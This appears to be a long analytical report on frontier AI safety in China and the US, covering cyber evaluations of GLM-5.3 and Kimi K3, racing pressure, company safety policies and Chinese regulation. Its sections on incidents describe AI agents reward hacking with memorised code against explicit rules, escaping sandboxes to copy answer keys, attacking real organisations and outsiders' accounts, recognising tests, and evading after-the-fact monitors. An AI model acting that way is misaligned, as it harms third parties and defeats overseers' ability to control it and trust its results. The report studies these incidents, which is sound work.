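Irregular's evaluation of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 covered both attack skills and obedience, which are easy to confuse. To test attack skills, Irregular used 13 simulated attacks in which each stage depended on the one before. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Kimi K3 had been the first open model to complete any scenario in this benchmark, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had completed one. Leading closed models have completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model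 raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, although Irregular tested them separately and the scenarios were not identical.

GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks. But it was following Irregular's instructions, so this result is evidence about misuse, not misalignment.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another part of the evaluation, which provides the evidence on obedience. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to support a finding it had already reached. No instruction forbade this, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, word for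 word, and used the code to reach correct answers.

Irregular calls this reward hacking. A milder explanation is that the model can't reliably tell what it has memorised from what it has worked out, in which case it failed to follow the rule rather than deliberately evading it. Memorised code is harmless in itself, but under either explanation a clear written prohibition did not work, and people control agents largely through such prohibitions.

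Tests by Alibaba support the same conclusion. In September, Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but it reported such attempts by its own model too. It did not measure whether any attempts succeeded.

### Whose test Kimi K3 left

In August 2026, reports spread that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test. A summary in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the sandbox as the government's, and Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* attributed the sandbox to UK AISI.

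Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, ran the test, and UK AISI took no part. According to a fuller version of the story in Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier worked independently, using software that UK AISI makes freely available to anyone. A UK AISI representative denied that the software had an inherent vulnerability, blamed Frontier's configuration, and said the company had offered no evidence for its claims. The mix-up was understandable, because UK AISI had run its own test of Kimi K3 with CAISI in July.

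Frontier wanted to test Kimi K3's defensive skills without internet access, but its setup let outgoing requests through. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the model found the gap during a routine check of its surroundings, reached GitHub with ordinary tools and copied the benchmark's reference solutions. Colville describes a narrower gap that let the model reach only selected websites, including GitHub. In both accounts, the model used a connection that Frontier had left open and did not attack anyone.

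Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the absence of guardrails makes Kimi K3 a very good hacking model. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) argues that taking the answer key is exactly what a malicious user would want. This conflates misalignment with misuse. A criminal wants an agent that carries out orders, and an agent that cheats on its task can fail a criminal as easily as a legitimate user. Looking up an answer also requires little hacking skill. The incident is decent evidence only that Kimi K3 will take a shortcut when it finds one.

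It also seems to contradict Reuters, since Kimi K3 did reach the internet. The two are consistent if an escape means getting out of the operator's control, which is how Reuters phrased its finding in October, in the report on Irregular's tests that The Straits Times carried. Nothing suggests that Frontier had difficulty stopping the model. By that standard, however, several of the American incidents were not escapes either, because in those cases too someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open.

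### The best score of 14 models

A Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had the best overall frontier-safety score of 14 models in at least one comparison, Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepSight. But Kimi K2, from the same family, made false claims in 88% of sessions in the contract-bidding experiment. National bias does not convincingly explain Kimi K2 Thinking's high score, because researchers at the same laboratory helped show that agents running on Chinese models fabricate files.

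A more likely explanation is that the two results measure different things. An overall score combines many tests, and a catastrophe may depend on only one of them. A model that scores 90 on nine tests and 20 on the tenth averages 83, so it ranks above a model that scores 80 on all ten. If the tenth test covers resistance to shutdown, the higher-ranked model may be the more dangerous one.

A model can also look safe because it is weak. If a test counts only successful deception or self-copying, a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Kimi K2 Thinking was far behind GPT-5 on CAISI's hacking exercises, so weakness could account for part of a good result on such tests. That part of the score would disappear as Moonshot's models improved.

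Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score overstates its safety in real use. A test can also understate a model's safety, because the model may take harmful steps only because it treats its surroundings as unreal. Anthropic had to deal with that possibility after its own models attacked real organisations.

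### The American incidents

The table sets the main American cases beside the Chinese ones. All became public in 2026.

| Agent | What it did | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | Broke out of a secure sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent | Breached an Australian government health portal | Australia |
| OpenAI models | Broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target | OpenAI |
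| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Anthropic |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic |
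| ROME | Connected to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency | Its developers |
| DeepSeek agents | Got around a block to reach GitHub and brought down internal systems | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | Copied test answers from GitHub | Frontier Security |

Meta also reported that a model had left a test environment and hacked an outside firm. UK AISI disclosed that agents in its tests had acted maliciously on GitHub. It had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify affected users.

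The Hugging Face attack stands out because the agents overcame a real barrier and worked together through a message board they had set up inside OpenAI's network. In the website case, by contrast, the models had internet access by mistake. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the sandbox had internet access so that evaluators could get a realistic picture of the models' abilities (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

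Anthropic's four incidents also began with a connection left open by mistake, in security exercises that one outside partner had built. In July the company treated the first three mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation and now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", in which it keeps working on the task even when this could do harm.

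The company reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The research model had stopped its attack in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. In the reruns, it attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

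Anthropic says the models never departed from their assigned task, tried to hide what they had done or coordinated with other agents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both claims come from the company whose models did the damage, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to records and staff.

### Why the known Chinese cases are milder

The obvious explanation for why agents running on American models got further is that they are better at hacking, and Irregular's results fit this. This can be the main explanation only if Chinese and American models have similar tendencies and differ mostly in skill, as the experiments on bidding and broken tools suggest. If so, incidents involving Chinese models should become more serious as those models catch up, unless developers correct the tendencies first.

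But ability can't be the whole explanation, because some Chinese models have already reached the level at which American models caused harm. Anthropic's earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber tests in July, and GLM-5.3 is even better.

Chinese developers' milder record may partly reflect fewer opportunities for such incidents. The Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which the agents had instructions to attack something. A developer that runs few of these tests will have few of these accidents. If that explains the Chinese record, the missing safety work has only delayed incidents until customers give agents similar jobs. But the explanation holds only if Chinese developers run few offensive tests in private as well as in public, which is uncertain. Z.ai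 trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, so its agents presumably had many chances to misbehave.

Kimi K3 did no harm when it went outside its test, but this is also less reassuring than it looks. The answers it needed were on a public website, so it had nothing to gain from attacking anyone. Claude had no public answers to find in its exercises, and its runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Worse incidents may have happened in China without being made public. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that he doesn't know whether there have been similar incidents, because companies might not report them publicly. Colville points out that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim before OpenAI published its own account, whereas under Chinese rules, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, not the public. Chinese companies also face less pressure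 from whistleblowers and outside scrutiny.

A developer might not know that such an incident has happened. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records of test runs and missed the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. A company that never made such a search could honestly report that it had found no incidents.

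However, an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack would stay hidden only if the victim also kept quiet. An American or European company would have little reason to protect a Chinese developer, though it might not be able to tell whose agent had attacked it. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a large attack on a foreign company that the victim could trace, but weak evidence against small incidents or attacks on victims inside China. Chinese agents have probably done less damage than American ones so far, but the reasons for this give little assurance about the next generation of models.

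### What developers can correct before release

Work on misalignment suits open models better than work on refusals does. Honest operators want good alignment training, so it would stay in most of the copies that matter for this risk, as would the resistance to hijacking that CAISI measured in GLM-5.2.

Operators can do only a limited amount to make agents safe themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risks from advanced models, found that agents still engage in reward hacking and reuse tools unsafely, and that safety reminders and constraints in the prompt give only superficial protection. Operators can also restrict an agent's network access and permissions, which helps regardless of the model's tendencies. A bank has the resources to do this properly. But the Korea Times describes a brief craze for OpenClaw in China, when even non-technical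 people experimented with agents. Few of them probably audited what those agents did.

Monitoring also takes skill. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another monitor, which reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately has no monitor unless they install one.

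Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce the problem at its source. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain part of the improvement, although it found no single cause for the original fault. It is also cautious about the figures because the recreation was a simulation and the newer models acted harmfully only after describing it as one.

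Testing before release would find only some of these faults. Anthropic tests its models far more than any Chinese developer is known to, but its audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. Anthropic could respond afterwards by improving its monitors and retraining its models. If Z.ai or Moonshot missed a similar fault in a model, the copies people had already downloaded would still have it.

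## The record on pressure to match release speed

Longer testing might catch more faults like the one in Mythos 5, but developers often say that competition leaves them too little time for it. If the racing argument is right about China, we would expect American companies to have released models faster or made weaker safety commitments when a Chinese model came close to matching theirs.

### What would count as evidence

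Companies sometimes attribute a decision to Chinese competition. Such statements are some evidence of why they acted, but China is also a convenient reason to give. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have cited a race with China when asking for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg did so in the Senate in 2018, nearly seven years before DeepSeek released R1. Such statements are more believable when the speaker isn't asking the government for anything.

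Changes in written safety policies are harder to explain away, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. But they only show what a company permits itself to do, which may differ from what it does.

Release dates are the most direct evidence of speed, but they can't show whether a company sped up unless we know when the model would otherwise have come out. The best comparison is a schedule the company announced before the Chinese model was released. Even if the company then released earlier than planned, an American rival might have been the cause.

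### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an impressive model in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The post is an unusually plain statement that a Chinese model made an American company speed up its releases.

The release dates give little support to Altman's statement that OpenAI would bring releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, but it had already set the end of January as its target when it announced the model in December. It had also said the larger o3 would follow shortly afterwards, but o3 came out only in April, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have brought forward its most capable model. Altman may have meant smaller products, or he may have been reassuring customers and investors in the week of Nvidia's record loss of market value.

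Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less surprised by R1. He pointed out in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the price of a given level of ability had been falling for years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much. Amodei took R1 as a reason to tighten export controls. He also told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could already build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. By that count, each of those American companies already had two to four domestic rivals before DeepSeek joined them.

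### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

On 15 April 2025, 12 weeks after R1, the company issued a new version of its frontier safety policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements. It said it would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed
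- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared. The last condition offers little protection if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk has the same weakness as comparing an open model's biology skills with those of models already public, because each step down can look small next to what others have done.

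The promise to acknowledge any adjustment is the most useful one for outsiders, because OpenAI would break it by using the clause quietly. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment, although GLM-5.3 looks much like the kind of release the clause describes. The clause is therefore evidence that OpenAI weakened its commitments, but not that it has acted on the change.

R1 may have prompted the clause, but the clause applies to developers in any country, and some American ones also meet its terms. In its 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, barely better than the Fs it gave the Chinese companies. According to Fortune, the same revision also made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. Pressure from careless rivals doesn't obviously explain that change, so OpenAI probably also had other reasons for loosening its policy.

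### Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead

Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

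Anthropic gives its full reasoning in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore lowered its promise because of pressure it expected from rivals.

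Anthropic still makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
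| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

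Anthropic does not promise to delay if a rival is close behind and careless. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, so the new policy allows a pause but no longer requires one.

Neither the policy's introduction nor its commitments on competitors name a country. The promise in the first row lapses as soon as any rival comes close. Anthropic's closest rivals have been American, and OpenAI alone would be enough to end the promise. A Chinese developer would affect it only if Anthropic were already well ahead of every American company.

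Chinese practice matters more for the second row, because one close competitor without a convincing safety case is enough to cancel the promise. No major Chinese developer has published the tests that such a case would need. But xAI's poor grades suggest that Anthropic would also have trouble counting on every American rival to make one.

Pressure from the US government is another possible explanation for the change, but a weak one. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* notes that the change coincided with a meeting between Amodei and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth's side reportedly told Anthropic to roll back safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. But that dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, while the dropped pledge was about when to stop developing new models.

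### The June 2026 order and GLM-5.2

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reports that this came three days after Fable 5's public launch. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched both models off for every customer to ensure compliance. Within days Z.ai released GLM-5.2, though sources differ on the date.

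These events are weak evidence of a race in which Washington held back an American company and a Chinese one took advantage. Z.ai could have timed the release in response to the order, but it must have trained the model well before June. The order also had little to do with keeping up with China. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Relations between the company and the government were already bad, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. Whatever the officials' motives, their order slowed an American developer down.

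The episode does show that a government can cut off access to a closed model more easily than to an open one. After one letter, everyone lost access to Fable 5, but a programmer in Germany could soon download GLM-5.2 and keep it. GLM-5.2 was a weaker substitute, about six months behind the American frontier in CAISI's tests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check their users' nationality. Such controls would not cover people who download published weights and run the model themselves. If such orders became common, American companies could argue with some justification that they were losing customers to China because of caution.

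### Pauses while GLM-5.3 was circulating

The best evidence against strong Chinese pressure on American release speed comes from August and September 2026. Both leading American companies stopped some of their work during those two months, even though Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights on 28 August.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

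OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards in place. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

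A company whose main fear was a Chinese rival would probably not have done this. OpenAI and Anthropic were, at least for a while, more concerned about problems with their own agents than about a strong free model from Z.ai.

The August pauses, however, lasted only two weeks, which is 7–12% of a lead of four to seven months, so even a company very worried about China could have accepted them. The September pause is better evidence because OpenAI set no end date. But OpenAI already had a strong new product to sell, since AFP reported that it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. These pauses do not show whether the companies would have paused for longer if no Chinese developer had been close.

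OpenAI restarted its largest run on the day GLM-5.3's weights became available, but Z.ai had launched the model two weeks earlier, and no public statement appears to connect the two events. Coincidences like this are common when companies release something every few weeks, so a date is poor evidence of Chinese pressure unless there is an earlier plan to compare it with.

American companies can also match each other's caution. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

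### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei made that commitment in September 2026 as part of a larger plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders time to check the work, while training continues.

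His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that China limits how much democracies can slow AI development, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

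Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it well. But most tests show an American lead of four to eight months, so by his own rule, democracies can't gain that much time by themselves. They would need a bigger lead or Chinese cooperation, and Amodei does want the lead to be "as large as possible". His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in its paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it.

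The rule also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13–14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies can distill American models and buy the same practice environments more cheaply. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would be learning from older models, and the gap might hardly change.

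That reasoning works best for delayed releases. If the United States instead limited computing power or the use of AI in AI research, ChinaTalk expects it would lose much, but probably not all, of its lead.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a lead of some months, and that this will speed up research as AI does more of the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A developer that lost 2% of its speed would fall about a week behind over a year.

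These estimates are rough, and the American advantage in computing power depends partly on export controls that could fail. But a week a year is so far below four months that even a large error would matter little. Amodei's limit makes a long slowdown much harder, but it does little to justify skipping dangerous-capability tests or keeping evaluators out.

Commercial pressure may constrain US developers more than competition from China does. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describing a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, a race he says Anthropic is winning. A bigger lead over China would not ease the pressure that Anthropic and OpenAI put on each other.

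### Qian's reply that no lead is enough

Amodei's rule works only if people can agree on how big the lead is and accept that it is big enough. Qian doubts that they ever will, and she considers the problem more psychological than technical. Nobody she asked in Washington could name a sufficient lead, so she infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better".

She argues that people confuse the race to build the best model with China's other apparent strengths. Some cite inputs to AI such as talent, electricity and data, while others cite outputs such as commercial products and the spread of open models. She thinks they mistake stated ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and a few examples for a general pattern.

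Chinese and American developers pretrain on largely the same internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other. China's surveillance system and closed platforms therefore give it less of an advantage in training than many people expect. Raw data also matters less now that post-training takes a growing share of developers' computing.

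The history of American warnings about China supports her, because the fear does not appear to have changed with the measured lag. Zuckerberg was already warning about Chinese competitors in 2018. Vice President JD Vance later said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", even while saying that the United States was ahead.

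Wanting a bigger lead can still be rational. The tests disagree by several months about the size of the lead, and anyone who believes that falling behind would be a disaster will want a margin for error. How large a margin depends on what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a slight advantage in frontier models would become military domination. Until someone shows this, no test can establish whether a lead is large enough.

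Qian's argument also fits politicians better than companies. The people she describes want export controls and oppose regulation, but they don't schedule OpenAI's releases. The people who set that schedule stopped work in August and September, when alarm about China was as high as ever. Chinese competition has probably affected American companies' release dates less than the rules they face.

### Would better Chinese safety work help?

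A Chinese developer that is close behind puts pressure on American companies even if it is careful, because it could overtake them. If it is careless, an American company also has the excuse that its own precautions achieve little if someone else will soon release the same capability without any. The table shows which changes in China would affect each condition that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amodei have written down.

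| Change by Chinese developers | OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | Amodei's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests, kept private | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Published tests and safeguards that outsiders can check | Could remove one reason to lower requirements | Would remove one obstacle | No effect |
| Slower progress on dangerous capabilities | Would make a triggering release less likely | Could take the developer out of the comparison | Would leave more room to slow down |

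Publishing tests would help less if the developer also published the weights, because safeguards that anyone can remove aren't comparable to those of a well-guarded closed model. To stop giving OpenAI a reason to use its clause, Z.ai would have to leave dangerous skills out of its open models or keep the weights of its most dangerous models private.

American companies would also have to believe what Chinese companies told them. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about its competitors, and DeepSeek's general assurance that it tests its models would not meet that standard. Outside evaluators could supply strong evidence if a Chinese company gave them the kind of access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, but people in Washington who distrust benchmarks might distrust the evaluators too.

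Even a convincing safety case from Chinese developers would not restore Anthropic's old pledge. Anthropic would still need the same evidence from every American competitor close to building such a model, and it would have no duty to pause alone if one of them refused to provide it.

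## Laws and state actions as a substitute for company safety work

The Chinese government could require the safety work that companies leave out, or do some of it itself. It already regulates in detail what chatbots may say, and it can stop a company from publishing a model. But officials have no reason to stop a release unless they know the model is dangerous, and Chinese law has little effect on copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

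### The tools Beijing has

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the rules that could apply. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, a company must register any model used in a public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before launch.

The Emergency Response Law covers every kind of disaster and divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need mass monitoring and prevention.

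TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It defines ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

| Tool | What officials can do with it | Main gap for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Keep a public service from launching until it passes | The required tests mainly concern content |
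| Emergency law and national plan | Organise prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery | Developers have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Incident reporting | Learn of serious cybersecurity incidents | The incident has already happened |
| Export control | Ban or license transfers of technology abroad | The new AI list is a draft and is lenient towards open models |
| Direct orders | Tell a company or public body to stop | Officials must first know about the danger |

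Chinese officials have intervened directly in several cases. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency centre had warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data.

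Rules on agents are also getting stricter. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If that standard required tests for deception or escape, it would make up for some of the safety work that companies aren't doing.

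### What Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 cover

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The frameworks are non-binding guidance, but they are the best official record of which dangers Chinese policymakers recognise.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It covers nearly thirty risks, including criminals training malicious models from open ones, terrorists learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of AI. One of its countermeasures is to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data, which worked well in the filtering experiments on small models. Its only countermeasure for open models is to better assess how their security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer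 find unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the internet regulator's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily check their safeguards. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real systems, and it raises the possibility that self-improving AI could escape human control.

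Version 3.0 covers much more than American debates about catastrophe do. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* notes that it also includes illegal content, threats to cultural diversity and other countries' export controls, which Version 3.0 treats as a risk to China's AI supply. Version 3.0 adds separate sections on agents and robots, and a five-level scale for grading risks. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the measures in Version 3.0 as recommendations.

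These recommendations can become rules fairly quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. A standard for dangerous-capability tests would probably be harder to write, because the science is less mature. Even if writing it took only a year, Chinese companies would release several more models in that time.

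### A proposal to use emergency law

Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain frontier safety policies. They first presented the proposal at a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

They fit this into the existing emergency system. Writing the policy and setting thresholds belong to the prevention phase, and regular tests to the monitoring phase. If something went wrong, the company would restrict access to the model and report to the authorities, and afterwards investigate and revise its policy. By catastrophe they mean harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

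If Z.ai had promised not to publish any model that builds a complete working exploit in more than 10% of attempts on ExploitBench, publishing GLM-5.3 would have broken that promise, because the model built one in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. Kimi K3 would have met the same limit, since it never built one in the joint American and British test. The 10% limit is hypothetical, and a company that chose its own could set it at 20%, which would have allowed GLM-5.3. Regulators would therefore have to approve the thresholds as well as require them.

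AI companies have often failed to keep voluntary safety promises. Zhipu, MiniMax and a third Chinese company, 01.AI, committed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none has. Eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had failed to publish one. Zhang and colleagues also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as a reason to put such duties into law.

The proposal looks feasible because Chinese regulators already require companies to test models against numerical pass marks. But its later phases rely on monitoring users and cutting off access, so for open-weight models nearly all the benefit would have to come from testing before release and a willingness to act on the results.

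### From Xi's speech to the November models

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). He also called for more awareness of risk and better measures against loss of control. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks people who heard only the call for open source misread the speech. He argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

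*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) by early July to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The ministry did not publish a draft until more than three months later. In that time, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3.

Z.ai's two-week delay appears to have been the company's own choice. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The delay was short, but it set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

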